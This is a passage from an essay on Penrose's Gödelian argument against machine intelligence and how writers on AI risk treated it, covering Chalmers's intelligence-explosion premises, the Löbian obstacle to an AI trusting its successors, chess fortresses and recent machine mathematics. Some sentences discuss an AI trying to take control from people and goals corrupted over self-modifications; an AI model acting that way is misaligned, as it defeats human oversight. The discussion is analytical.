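It is hard to tell how often critics used Penrose's argument against forecasts of this kind. The clearest case is Penrose himself, in 1990. His review caused some argument, and Neal (1990) was still debating it with readers of two other newsgroups in March. Most of the direct evidence comes from newsgroup messages, a few book reviews and Vinge's single passage. None of it measures what the public or other researchers believed, and people who rejected the forecasts because of Penrose may never have written about them.

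Hanson noted in *Has Penrose Disproved A.I.?* that the few reviewers who agreed with Penrose didn't seem to have paid much attention to his specific arguments, and had always thought AI was bogus. If they were typical, Penrose gave existing sceptics the support of a famous physicist but changed few minds. Hanson was not neutral, however, and reviewers tend to have settled opinions already.

At the end of the decade, at least two prominent critics relied on Searle's Chinese room argument. The philosopher Colin McGinn, reviewing for *The New York Times* in January 1999, called it "devastating", according to Moravec's (1999) *Letter re. "Hello, HAL"*. Moravec replied that a person following the rules by hand would need perhaps 50,000 years to produce one second of intelligent conversation, so nobody should trust their intuitions about it. When Searle used the same argument that spring against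 the inventor Ray Kurzweil, Moravec sent another letter (1999), this time to *The New York Review of Books*. Critics who only wanted to deny that computers understand anything had good reason to prefer Searle's argument, because it was quick to explain and required no mathematical logic or new physics, but it did not challenge forecasts of what machines would do.

The forecasters mentioned Penrose mainly to answer him or set him aside. Kurzweil did so in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he predicted human-level machines by 2029 and a singularity in 2045. In a chapter of replies to critics, he discussed the quantum theory of microtubules and argued that even if brains did use quantum computing, engineers could build machines that used it too. This answers the popular version of the theory, in which the brain is a quantum computer, but not Penrose's stronger claim that the brain does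 something noncomputable.

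## Why AI risk arguments stopped depending on the question, from 2000

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) answered the noncomputability claim that Kurzweil had left unrefuted. He set out the argument for an intelligence explosion as a list of premises, so that opponents would have to choose one to deny. He did not rely on the detailed criticism of Penrose he had published fifteen years earlier.

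### The risk argument in premises

In 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better ones, leading to an intelligence explosion. Good called it the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

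Chalmers used "AI" for artificial intelligence at least equal to an average person's, and "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
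4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each line also assumes that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, as a nuclear war or a decision to halt the research might.

An argument about risk must also show that such systems will have very large effects on the world and that some of these may be disastrous. Chalmers mentioned a cure for all known diseases among the possible benefits and the end of the human race among the dangers. He thought even a small chance of a singularity would be a good reason to consider how to influence the outcome. This makes Penrose's task harder, because someone who gives him a 20 per cent chance of being right still has reason to worry about the 80 per cent chance that he is wrong.

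The Gödelian objection applies most directly to premise 1, for which Chalmers gave two arguments. The first is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it (simulate its internal processes closely enough to roughly reproduce its behavior), and that the emulation will be an AI. He took Lucas to deny that the brain is only a machine. Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denied that any computational machine could emulate it, while Searle and the philosopher Ned Block denied that an emulation would necessarily have a mind. The second argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster.

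Premise 3 depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considered this the most crucial assumption in that part of the argument. If a 10 per cent improvement leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting level. Hanson had raised this kind of doubt in 1998 without appealing to Gödel.

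Chalmers also restated the argument without assuming that intelligence is a single measurable thing. He supposed that systems with more of some capacity G are proportionately better at creating systems with still more of it, and that people can build a system with more G than they have. He also supposed that large enough increases in G bring increases in some other capacity H that people care about. G and H will then both grow explosively. His example for G was programming ability, and H might be some kind of reasoning. To block this version, a Gödelian has to show that no computer could be better than people at programming, and the incompleteness theorems don't show that.

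### If the Gödelian argument simply fails

Readers who accept the logicians' replies to Lucas and Penrose can dismiss the objection as mistaken. Chalmers thought so too, but gave this only a sentence and a footnote. Refuting Penrose's argument removes an objection to premise 1 but gives no reason to believe it, because the mind could be noncomputable even if his argument for that fails. The case for emulation also assumes that a computer can simulate the physics of the brain as closely as necessary, which Penrose doubted too.

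Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who studies the limits of quantum computers, argued in *PHYS771 Lecture 10.5* that the most plausible version of Penrose's argument rests on an asymmetry between what people know about computers and what they know about brains. For any known program M, one can construct the sentence "M never outputs this sentence", which works against M much as a Gödel sentence does. Turning that sentence into mathematics requires a complete description of how M works. Nobody has such a description of Penrose's brain, so nobody can construct a mathematical version of the sentence about him.

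This real difference between programs and people explains some of the argument's appeal. But it may only reflect what people know so far. It would be permanent if no program could describe a brain, which Penrose wanted to prove.

### Consciousness and what machines can do

Chalmers answered Searle and Block by defining intelligence, for his argument, purely in terms of behaviour. He argued that systems producing apparently superintelligent outputs will transform the world whether or not they are conscious or "truly" intelligent.

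Aaronson made a related point with a joke, the "Gödel CAPTCHA". A CAPTCHA is a test, such as reading distorted letters, that a computer can set and mark but that computers of the day can't pass. Aaronson's version asks whether you believe the Gödel sentence of some reasonable formal system, and then whether you are a human or a machine. A human who says yes to the first question passes, but a machine that gives the same answer fails, on the grounds that it lacks the necessary microtubules and so can't have arrived at the answer properly. If machines differ from people only in how they arrive at the same answers, the difference has no bearing on what machines might do to the world.

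The stipulation about behaviour sets aside Searle's argument but not Penrose's, because Penrose denied that computers could reproduce the behaviour. His best answer to this line of thought is that understanding affects what people do. Someone who understands why a procedure works can tell when it has stopped working and think of another. A machine that merely follows the procedure may do equally well in familiar conditions but fail when they change. Any machine that tried to take control from people would keep meeting unfamiliar conditions, because people would be trying to stop it. On this view, machines without understanding could still cause terrible accidents, but they couldn't outwit humanity.

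This is a serious reply because it accepts that danger depends on capability. But Penrose must then say how far a machine can get without understanding, and he can't use Gödel's theorem to work that out. A machine might cope with change by learning from far more examples than any person ever sees, or by considering far more possibilities. The only way to find out whether that is enough for a given task is to look at how machines perform.

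Aaronson also doubted that noncomputability would help explain consciousness. If being a Turing machine doesn't feel like anything, he asked, why would adding a device that solves the halting problem change that?

### Building the noncomputable part

Chalmers's main reply to Lucas, Penrose and Dreyfus was that a singularity does not require the AI to be a computer. People might learn to use whatever noncomputable processes the brain relies on, as Vinge and Lovejoy had also argued. Dreyfus argued that the brain doesn't follow symbolic rules, but artificial systems such as neural networks don't have to follow them either. The reply also works against Lucas, who had said that people might one day manufacture a mind, but that it should not be called a machine.

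The argument from evolution survives as well. Penrose could agree that evolution produced human intelligence by natural means, whatever physics it made use of.

His best answer is that nobody knows what this physics is. Chalmers allowed centuries for premise 1, but nobody can estimate how long it takes to discover an unknown law of nature and then build devices that exploit it. An AI that relied on such devices might also be harder to improve. Chalmers expected AI+ to follow AI because people can usually extend the methods that produce an AI, for instance by improving a program or a learning algorithm. He made an exception for brain emulation, since a more accurate emulation of a brain is not a more intelligent one. Engineers who copied a process in the brain without understanding it well might have the same difficulty making their AI more intelligent.

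Copying could also be a problem, because an unknown quantum state, unlike an ordinary program, cannot be copied. Aaronson described this as the direction he would take if he were a quantum mystic. He discussed an imaginary teleportation machine that scans a traveller, sends the information to Mars and destroys the original. If some of the information that makes you who you are is quantum information, the machine can't work that way, and you would have a good reason not to step inside. An artificial mind that stored something essential in quantum states couldn't be copied that way either. But Aaronson doubted that even one qubit would last long in the brain, and long-term memories seem to depend on the strengths of synapses, which a machine could in principle scan and duplicate.

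If Penrose is right about the brain, engineers may still build superhuman machines, but there is less reason to expect those machines to arrive soon, improve quickly or be cheap to reproduce.

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reject even the possibility of engineering such a system. According to a review in Philosophy News, they hold that people cannot emulate a system like the human mind, either with mathematical models or by creating synthetic organisms in a laboratory. They also question whether engineers can be expected to repeat what evolution did. If correct, these objections undermine both of Chalmers's arguments for premise 1. But people don't always need a model of a system to produce something that does the same work. For example, farmers bred better crops for thousands of years without a mathematical description of a plant.

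Chalmers's reply does not answer one objection he named, that human-level AI may be impossible if something nonphysical affects how the brain works and nobody can reproduce or emulate it. He was sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness but saw little evidence for this nonphysical influence, though he did not consider the matter entirely settled. A Gödelian could hold that such an influence exists, but Penrose did not.

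### Finite conversations and practical tasks

Even a successful Gödelian argument would concern an ideal mathematician with unlimited time. Boyer and Maudlin had objected that a program could reproduce any actual person's finite output, and Aaronson extended this to everything the person might say. A table could list the person's response to every question anyone could ask within a million years, given everything said before, and could include voice, gestures and facial expressions. The table is finite, so a program could contain it and look up the answers. For the same reason, some finite machine could pass any exam or hold any conversation of limited length.

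No one could build this machine, because there are 30¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁷⁷, ways to type a 1,000-character message with 30 symbols, and the observable universe contains only around 10⁸⁰ atoms. The table therefore shows that the behaviour is computable, but not that any practical computer could produce it.

A person who lived for ever would need an infinite table. Aaronson thought this was irrelevant, because people decide that others have minds after a few minutes of conversation, sometimes only by email. Some fairly small amount of conversation must therefore be enough to convince them.

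According to Aaronson, Penrose conceded in *Shadows of the Mind* that a huge table could simulate a mathematician, but replied that this would not be a "proper" simulation because nobody would have reason to believe any given statement in it. Aaronson objected that this reply gives up the claim that computers can't even simulate human intelligence. If one has to look inside a machine to find out whether it thinks, Penrose's position is hard to distinguish from Searle's.

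He then suggested, more charitably, that Penrose may have meant that no program much shorter than a list of all possible conversations could simulate a person. This reading fits Penrose's answer to Maudlin about the astronomers.

Understood this way, Penrose's claim is intelligible and might be true. But it belongs to computational complexity, which studies how much time and memory a task requires, and the theorems of Gödel and Turing don't settle it. No one knows how to prove it either, and researchers have made little progress in showing that particular finite tasks require enormous circuits. That problem is closely related to the unsolved question of whether P equals NP (whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve).

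The tasks that matter for AI risk are finite in the same way. Breaking into a computer network, designing a chip or persuading an official does not require certifying that one's own mathematics is consistent, and nobody who does these things has a method that is guaranteed to work. Muehlhauser (2016) proposed a definition of human-level AI in a study of AI timelines for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that was investigating risks from AI. The machine must do 95 per cent of the occupations listed by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics at least as well as a worker of median skill, with up to six months of training and at up to 10,000 times the worker's cost. A machine could meet this definition without being able to work as a mathematician.

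Penrose would say that people use the same understanding in every occupation as in mathematics, so a machine without it would fail at far more than 5 per cent of occupations. He may be right about how people think, but that would not mean a machine has to do each job the way people do. Chess programs had already shown that a machine can sometimes use a different method.

Chalmers noted that the path to superintelligence need not begin at the human level. A system less intelligent than people overall could in principle start the process if it could improve itself or design better systems. He wasn't sure such a system is possible, since people are the clearest example of something that might be able to amplify intelligence.

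### How writers on AI risk treated the objection

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, later one of the best-known writers on AI risk, defined superintelligence in a 1998 paper as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. He left open whether it would be a digital computer, cultured brain tissue or something else, and whether it would be conscious. This definition already avoids most of the dispute with Penrose because it is based on performance.

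Brain emulation is harder to separate from the dispute. In their 2008 roadmap for emulating whole brains, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom explicitly assumed that either brain activity is computable or any uncomputable part of it makes no relevant difference to behaviour. Penrose denied both. Sandberg and Bostrom also considered quantum effects, citing Tegmark's estimates of how fast these disappear. They judged that if such effects did matter, emulation would be more complex but still possible with a suitable quantum computer. Kurzweil gave the same answer, and it has the same gap.

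Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, began with an argument based on hardware. As Chalmers quotes him, he wrote in 1996 that computing speed doubles every two subjective years of work. Once machines do the work, the first doubling takes two years, but the machines are then twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on, for a total of four years. He expected a singularity by 2021. He later marked the article obsolete and stopped endorsing the hardware argument, to which Penrose's objection had applied especially well. In a 2008 chapter, he described an AI that doesn't hate people but harms them because it has other uses for their atoms. Such an AI has to be good at achieving its goals to be dangerous, whatever its thinking is like from the inside.

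Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) explicitly explained why they set Penrose aside. They did not assume that human-level intelligence can run on a conventional computer, or that intelligent machines would be conscious or have intentions like those of people. They therefore concluded that the arguments of Lucas, Dreyfus, Searle, Block, Penrose and others against these assumptions "are not objections to AI", a shorter form of Chalmers's reply, which they cited. However, Penrose's view differs from Searle's in implying that any research programme using ordinary computers will fall short of human-level intelligence.

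In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom again took no position on how such a system would work or whether it would have experiences. He said that consciousness might matter greatly for moral questions, but that his subject was the causes and consequences of superintelligence.

Open Philanthropy went further in the same direction. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined "transformative AI" roughly as AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system could meet this definition even if it lacked many human abilities. Muehlhauser wrote in his study of timelines that the organisation was mostly interested in "what machines can do, not how they do it".

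Open Philanthropy's files also contain a copy of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on the Lucas–Penrose argument, printed on 1 June 2016. Muehlhauser (2016) listed the article as a source in a second study, which asked what to learn from past AI forecasts. He discussed Gödel's theorem there only in connection with the librarian Mortimer Taube, who had argued in 1961 that the theorem rules out machine intelligence, so he probably cited the article for that discussion. Muehlhauser was not persuaded, because Taube never seemed to explain why a machine couldn't be intelligent without violating the theorem if the brain can. Lucas and Penrose answer that the theorem doesn't apply to the brain because the brain is not a formal system. Muehlhauser did not assess their arguments, but he listed the merits of Taube's and Lucas's critiques among the questions he might have investigated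 with more time.

By contrast, he was very impressed by Dreyfus's 1965 report on the AI methods of the day, and thought its criticisms had been largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. A forecaster could use them to judge how soon particular methods were likely to work, but could learn nothing about dates from an argument against every possible program without accepting it completely.

### Stated reasons and likely explanations

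Chalmers, Bostrom, Muehlhauser and Salamon all explained in writing why they did not pursue the question, and nearly all their reasons concern its relevance. It is less clear why so many others working on AI risk said nothing about Penrose. They may have agreed with Chalmers or never considered the question.

One likely explanation is that the early discussion attracted people who already believed that machines could think. Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of 65 collected forecasts came from three groups, one of them a close circle of futurists who had met through mailing lists in the 1990s. Chalmers observed in 2010 that the discussion had mostly taken place outside universities, so philosophers familiar with the Gödelian literature would have had few chances to raise it.

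The argument is also hard to evaluate. In *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* (2014), Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, including suffering that future AI might cause, first proposed that people recognise a Gödel sentence by informal pattern-matching, which a formal system could model without formally proving the sentence. He then tried treating each physical state of a person as a "theorem" derived from the previous state, but couldn't see how such a system would do arithmetic. He eventually decided that he had misunderstood the argument and that his replies were no longer apt. (The usual answer to his puzzle is to count only the arithmetical statements that the machine asserts as its theorems, and to ignore its other states.) People have little incentive to spend weeks finding out where an objection goes wrong if they can show in a paragraph that it doesn't affect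 the conclusion.

Later progress in machine learning probably also mattered, because it gave people actual systems to argue about. None of these explanations is evidence that Penrose was wrong.

The objection persisted outside the literature on AI risk. *Will AI Succeed?*, a survey by the computer scientist William Rapaport, has sections on Gödel's theorem, Lucas and Turing under the question of whether mathematical thinking is computable. Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) combines Lucas and Penrose with Dreyfus and evidence from neuroscience to argue against both the computational theory of mind and artificial general intelligence. The Gödelian argument applies to the computational theory of mind. To use it against artificial general intelligence, one must also show that a machine can match human performance only by working as the human mind does.

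### Trusting a successor

AI risk researchers returned to Gödel's theorems as a problem in designing machines. If an AI builds a better AI, which builds another, the first AI's goals might get lost. Ideally, each system would approve a successor only after proving that the successor will serve the same goal. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a theoretical program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change is useful. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found a problem with a simple version of this idea.

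Suppose that an agent reasons in a formal system T and takes an action only if T proves that the action achieves its goal. It is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule, also using T. The agent can't predict everything its successor will do, since the successor is supposed to be cleverer. It therefore has to argue in general terms that the successor will act only on what T proves, and that what T proves is true. Write □X for "T proves X". For each possible action, with X standing for "this action achieves the goal", the agent needs T to prove

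□X → X

By Löb's theorem, if T proves □X → X, then T already proves X. So the agent would have to have proved in advance that every action its successor might consider achieves the goal, including actions that don't, which is impossible if T is sound.

(Gödel's second theorem is a special case. If X is 0 = 1, then □X → X says in effect that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T proves this, it also proves 0 = 1.)

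The agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker system. Suppose each system in a sequence starting with T₀ adds the principle that whatever the previous one proves is true. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can then approve a successor that uses T₉₉, which can approve one that uses T₉₈. This resembles the sequence of ever stronger systems that Good and Lucas argued about, but it runs in reverse and ends after a hundred generations. Each machine would have to be a less powerful reasoner than the one that built it, whereas in an intelligence explosion each would be more powerful.

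Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described technical ways to avoid the obstacle but thought they had only partly solved the underlying problem. They left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should decide whether to modify itself, and any realistic agent would have to reason that way.

Human mathematicians would have the same difficulty if they insisted on proving that their own methods are sound, as Chalmers and McCullough had argued against Penrose. In practice, people trust students and colleagues who reason as they do, without demanding a proof. Engineers can likewise approve a new system because it has passed their tests, so Löb's theorem does not stop machines from building better machines. But tests leave some chance of error. If each change has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the system's goals, the risk is very small after ten changes, but corruption is almost certain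 after a billion.

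## Machine mathematics and Penrose's claims about understanding, 1986 to 2026

Penrose's claim based on Gödel's theorem concerns everything an idealised mathematician could establish, so no list of what machines have done can decide it. But he also expected computers to do badly at certain things because they don't understand what they are doing. People can test that expectation, although he set no firm date for it. Chess was one of his favourite examples.

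### The wall of pawns

In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose described a position in which Black is ahead by two rooks and a bishop but can't get at White, whose pawns form an unbroken wall across the board. White can draw just by moving the king around behind the wall. When the computer Deep Thought played White, it took a rook with a pawn, which opened the wall and lost the game.

According to Plus Magazine's review of the book, Penrose's diagnosis was that the machine could look far ahead through moves and countermoves but had no concept of a pawn barrier. This seems right about Deep Thought, because a program that mainly searches and counts material would favour winning a rook, which improves the count immediately, over keeping a pawn barrier intact, which does not.

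The review also describes Penrose as using Gödel's theorem to show that a computer could never discover, for example, what the barrier implies. The theorem can't show this because chess is finite, as Dennett's checkmate analogy assumed, so a program could in principle evaluate every position correctly. Programmers can also give a machine the missing concept of a fortress, a defence that the stronger side can't break. In 2012, Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko published a method for detecting fortresses.

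### The puzzle of 2017

In March 2017 the newly founded Penrose Institute published another blocked position, which it said would defeat a computer but not an average human player. It invited people to send in their solutions and hoped to scan the brains of the quickest solvers for signs of insight. White is to move:

- White has a king on e2 and pawns on a2, b3, c4 and c6.
- Black has a king on a6, a queen on a5, rooks on a4 and b5, bishops on e5, f4 and g3, and pawns on a3, b4, c5, b6 and a7.

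Black's pieces on the left of the board block one another, and White's pawn on c6 keeps the black king off b7, its only free square. So Black can move only the bishops. All three bishops travel on dark squares, so they can never capture White's pawns, which all stand on light squares, or check a king that stays on light squares. White draws by moving the king between light squares in the open part of the board, without moving the c6 pawn or capturing either rook.

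Chess engines misjudged the position badly. ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* (2017) reported that Fritz 13 rated Black the equivalent of 31.72 pawns ahead and Houdini 5 rated Black 24.91 ahead. Stockfish 8 still rated Black about 28 pawns ahead after five minutes, according to the Chess.com article *Will This Position Help Understand Human Consciousness?*

The engines played the position much better than they evaluated it. The programmer Dann Corbit ran Komodo 10 on the puzzle and posted the output in the online discussion *Penrose Puzzle*. After searching more than a billion positions, Komodo still evaluated Black as about 33 pawns ahead, but it chose to move the king to f3, which draws. Corbit expected every strong engine to draw in actual play. In a later explanation, reprinted in Futility Closet's *Black and White* (2020), Penrose conceded that Fritz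 and Stockfish had played the position correctly but maintained that they did not understand it.

Penrose also asked whether White could exploit the programs' lack of understanding to win. In *Chess position by Roger Penrose*, the chess master Sagar Shah wrote that he thought about it for ten minutes and concluded that White can't force a win. But some programs set to a low skill level avoided a draw by repetition, lost their bishops one by one and eventually let White's pawn promote. Penrose needed to show that a false evaluation can lead to bad play, but he could do so only with weakened programs.

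Frederic Friedel, who wrote the ChessBase article, thought there were better examples. He had published one in 1992 in which White, already far behind in material, can draw only by sacrificing more. Engines playing White choose the wrong plan and lose. Such a position tests how a program plays, not just the evaluation it displays.

The Institute had claimed that the three bishops force a computer into a search beyond all the computing power on Earth. This is true only of a program that searches blindly. The bishops can occupy 26 dark squares, so there are 2,600 ways to place them, and the white king has at most 48 squares left. Counting whose turn it is, that makes about 250,000 positions with the other pieces fixed. A forum post, *A chess problem solvable by intuition but not by computers*, gives about 491,400, which is also a small number for a computer. H. G. Muller, another chess programmer,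 pointed out in the *Penrose Puzzle* discussion that a simple check of which piece blocks which reduces the problem to three bishops against a king. He estimated that a program could then tabulate every case in about a tenth of a second. Ordinary engines don't make this check because their programmers design them to beat other engines, and such positions almost never occur in games.

### AlphaZero and the Penrose positions

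Muller's check works because a person has already noticed what matters. In *Diversifying AI* (2023), Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues asked whether a program could learn to judge such positions by itself. They used AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system that starts with the rules of chess and learns by playing against itself. Its neural network estimates which moves are promising and how the game is likely to end, and a search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations.

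The team collected 53 fortresses and similar positions, including the 2017 puzzle, and called them the Penrose set. They trained AlphaZero in several ways and measured how often it evaluated the positions correctly:

| Where the practice games started | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The normal opening position | 3.64% |
| The positions in the Penrose set | 96.23% |
| Some positions in the set, with the test on the others | 88.24% |
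| One Penrose position, with the test on a different one | 11.76% |

The program learned by trial and error, without being given the solutions, that White can hold the position, so a computable process was enough. Zahavy and colleagues concluded that the difficulty was not "fundamental or incomputable". Similar positions had rarely come up in AlphaZero's ordinary games, and it generalised poorly to unfamiliar ones.

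But the last row of the table supports part of what Penrose said. A moderately good human player can grasp the idea of a barrier from one example, or from none, and apply it to a barrier of a different shape. AlphaZero needed practice on many similar positions, even though it was far stronger than any human at ordinary chess. Zahavy and colleagues agreed that a gap remained between human and machine thinking. They narrowed it by training a team of machine players and rewarding them for playing differently from one another. Some of these players solved Penrose positions they had never practised. However, the best scores came from choosing the right player after looking up the answer, and without the answer it was often hard to tell which player was right.

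### Language models at the chessboard

Language models learn mainly from text, so they could in principle connect a position with what people have written about fortresses. Their chess was weak until recently. *ChessArena* (2025) found that they did relatively poorly on puzzles, and that OpenAI's o3 did best. Most models could not keep track of the pieces when they had to play without seeing the board.

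*Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026) reports that an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, solved between 0 and 16 per cent of the chess puzzles, depending on the theme, while GPT-5, from August 2025, solved between 68 and 100 per cent. The themes are mostly tactical, such as forks, sacrifices and short forced mates, and don't include fortresses, so these scores are weak evidence of how a model would handle Penrose's example. Asking a model about the 2017 position would also be a poor test, because the solution has been on the internet for years. A good test would need new blocked positions, and would have to examine both how the model played them and how it described them.

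### Programs that check Gödel's proof

Gödel's reasoning is itself a proof, and programs have been able to check it since 1986. This casts doubt on the picture that makes Penrose's argument most persuasive, in which a machine prints theorems while a person outside follows Gödel's reasoning and sees something the machine can't.

A user of a proof assistant writes definitions and the steps of a proof in a formal language, and the program accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules. In 1986 Natarajan Shankar checked Gödel's first incompleteness theorem for a formal theory of finite sets, using a program by Robert Boyer and J Moore. Russell O'Connor published a checked proof for arithmetic in 2005, using the proof assistant Coq. In 2013 Lawrence Paulson completed proofs of both incompleteness theorems in another assistant, Isabelle. His proof of the second theorem was apparently the first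 to be checked by machine.

The people in these projects supplied the ideas. They decided how to code formulas, stated the theorem and broke the proof into lemmas that the program could manage. The program filled in routine steps and rejected anything that didn't follow. This was most useful for the second theorem, because F has to prove facts about its own proofs, such as the fact that if F proves a statement, it also proves that it does so. Textbooks often leave such steps to the reader, but Paulson followed an unusually detailed written proof by Stanisław Świerczkowski.

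The checked theorem includes the part that is supposed to need insight: if the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true and the system doesn't prove it. Isabelle's own logic is stronger than the theory of finite sets that Paulson studied, so it can prove that theory consistent, and then prove its Gödel sentence true without assuming consistency. A mathematician who trusts the axioms because they are true of finite sets reasons in much the same way. Isabelle's logic has its own Gödel sentence, as does every stronger system.

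In *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, McCarthy (2006) recalled that the imaginary program in his review of Penrose had offered to prove Gödel's theorem for any suitable system. By then, real programs had checked such proofs, although people had directed them. Carrying out Gödel's reasoning step by step therefore does not require consciousness. Penrose could reply that he meant understanding the steps, not checking them, and that in all three projects the understanding was Shankar's, O'Connor's or Paulson's. That describes the three projects fairly, but the reply then depends on whether programs can find proofs as well as check them.

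### Mathematics that machines produced, 2025 and 2026

At the International Mathematical Olympiad of July 2025, a contest for school students, a Google DeepMind system and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. Both wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. The olympiad's coordinators graded DeepMind's answers, and OpenAI had former medallists grade its model's. The start-up Harmonic produced solutions to five problems in Lean, a proof assistant, so a program could check every step.

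Olympiad problems have short solutions that people already know. FrontierMath, a set of problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, is closer to research, especially its hardest part, Tier 4. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 per cent of it. Epoch published a corrected version in June 2026, after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the 43 corrected Tier 4 problems. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to a report that month by the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

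These scores measure final answers, which a program can compare with the correct ones. A model can reach a correct answer through a faulty argument, so the 43 results are not verified proofs. But the problems were chosen so that their answers would be very hard to guess, and a rise from 5 per cent to nearly all of them in fourteen months is strong evidence of real ability.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They include claims about the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers, and about a case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Many come with proofs in Lean. OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors, and their results remain the company's claims until outside mathematicians have checked them.

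A Lean proof is much better evidence, because the program that checks it doesn't rely on the model that wrote it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim, since a correct proof of a badly stated theorem can be worthless. They also have to judge whether the result is new and worth having. Lean can't do either task, but together they take far less work than checking hundreds of long arguments line by line.

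This record is evidence against a practical ceiling on machine mathematics somewhere below human research. In the 1990s Penrose's defenders could reasonably say that programs checked proofs or searched for them mechanically, and that people supplied the insight. Systems now find long arguments that nobody gave them. They learned from an enormous amount of human mathematics, so one can still say that human understanding made them possible, though the same is true of human mathematicians, who learn from earlier ones.

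The 722 manuscripts don't refute Penrose's claim of noncomputability, because they are a finite body of work, as is everything mathematicians have ever written. Boyer and Aaronson pointed out that for any finite output, there is a program that could produce it, so neither record can show what an ideal mathematician could do without limit. The Lean proofs fit Penrose's theorem-based claim well. Apart from any that add axioms, they all prove theorems of one formal system, Lean's own, which can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent. A mathematician may be confident that it is, but a model can generate the same claim and the same reasons for it.

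### What Penrose says now

Penrose has kept to his view. In the 2017 remarks that Futility Closet reprints, he said that human minds achieve things the most powerful supercomputers can't, and suggested that computers might never be better than people in areas such as creativity. In a 2025 interview with the online channel This Is World, he again appealed to Gödel's theorem and argued that intelligence requires understanding and understanding requires consciousness, so "artificial intelligence" is the wrong name for what computers do.

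This is consistent with what Penrose wrote in 1989. But if nothing without consciousness counts as intelligent, no success at mathematics can show that a computer is intelligent, and calling computers unintelligent no longer implies that they will fail at anything. To keep his disagreement with Searle about what computers can simulate, Penrose has to name some performance that machines won't match. Creativity was a clear example in 2017. If even a modest share of the new manuscripts turn out to be correct and original, that example will be hard to defend for mathematics.

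### Doubts about machine consciousness that don't use Gödel

Many scientists and philosophers who study consciousness share Penrose's doubt that computers could have it, but for other reasons. In the *Nature* article *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, Seth, Block and Tononi (2026) grant that language models can imitate thought and feeling with great skill, but cite evidence from neuroscience that intelligence alone is not enough for subjective experience. They separate intelligence from consciousness, whereas Penrose ties the two together and expects machines to lack both.

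The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in *The illusion of conscious AI* (2025) that people assume intelligence and consciousness go together because they do in human beings. Fluent language strengthens the assumption, he wrote, which is why people wonder whether chatbots are conscious but don't wonder the same about AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. He also doubts that the brain is a computer, because a computer's software is separate from its hardware and the brain has no such clean division. Even a single neuron is a very complicated living thing, and he thinks consciousness may depend on being alive.

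In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), Seth argues mainly against computational functionalism, the view that carrying out the right computation is sufficient for consciousness. Penrose also rejects this view, but one can reject it, as Searle did, and still think that a computer could do everything a person does. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi holds that consciousness depends on how the parts of a physical system affect one another, not on which program it runs. On his theory, a conventional computer could simulate a whole brain and have almost no experience. Seth's arguments and Tononi's theory do not require a noncomputable process, nor does Block's doubt that emulating a brain would necessarily produce a mind.

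Their conclusion is also controversial. A group of nineteen philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers concluded in 2023 that many mainstream theories of consciousness imply "no obvious technological barriers" to conscious AI. Schwitzgebel (2025), a philosopher in the group, still treats the question as open. A later version of his book, *AI and Consciousness*, cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers in which 25 per cent expected conscious AI within ten years and 70 per cent by 2100. The beliefs of people who build these systems are not strong evidence about consciousness.

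Like Penrose, some critics deny machines both consciousness and understanding. Pope Leo XIV wrote in a 2026 encyclical that AI systems do not understand what they produce, because they lack the emotional, relational and spiritual perspective through which people grow in wisdom. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Don't dethrone consciousness!* (2026), which quotes him, considers denying understanding the weaker form of the argument. It recommends accepting that the systems are capable and denying only that they experience anything, a position that doesn't have to be revised each time a machine proves another theorem.

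The recent doubt that comes closest to Penrose's concerns chaos. Highfield (2026), in *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully*, argues that if consciousness depends on reproducing the brain's continuous physics very exactly, digital computers may be unable to do it. His example is a rule that takes a number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by a constant and keeps only the part after the point. With 2 as the constant and 0.1011 in binary as the starting number, the results are

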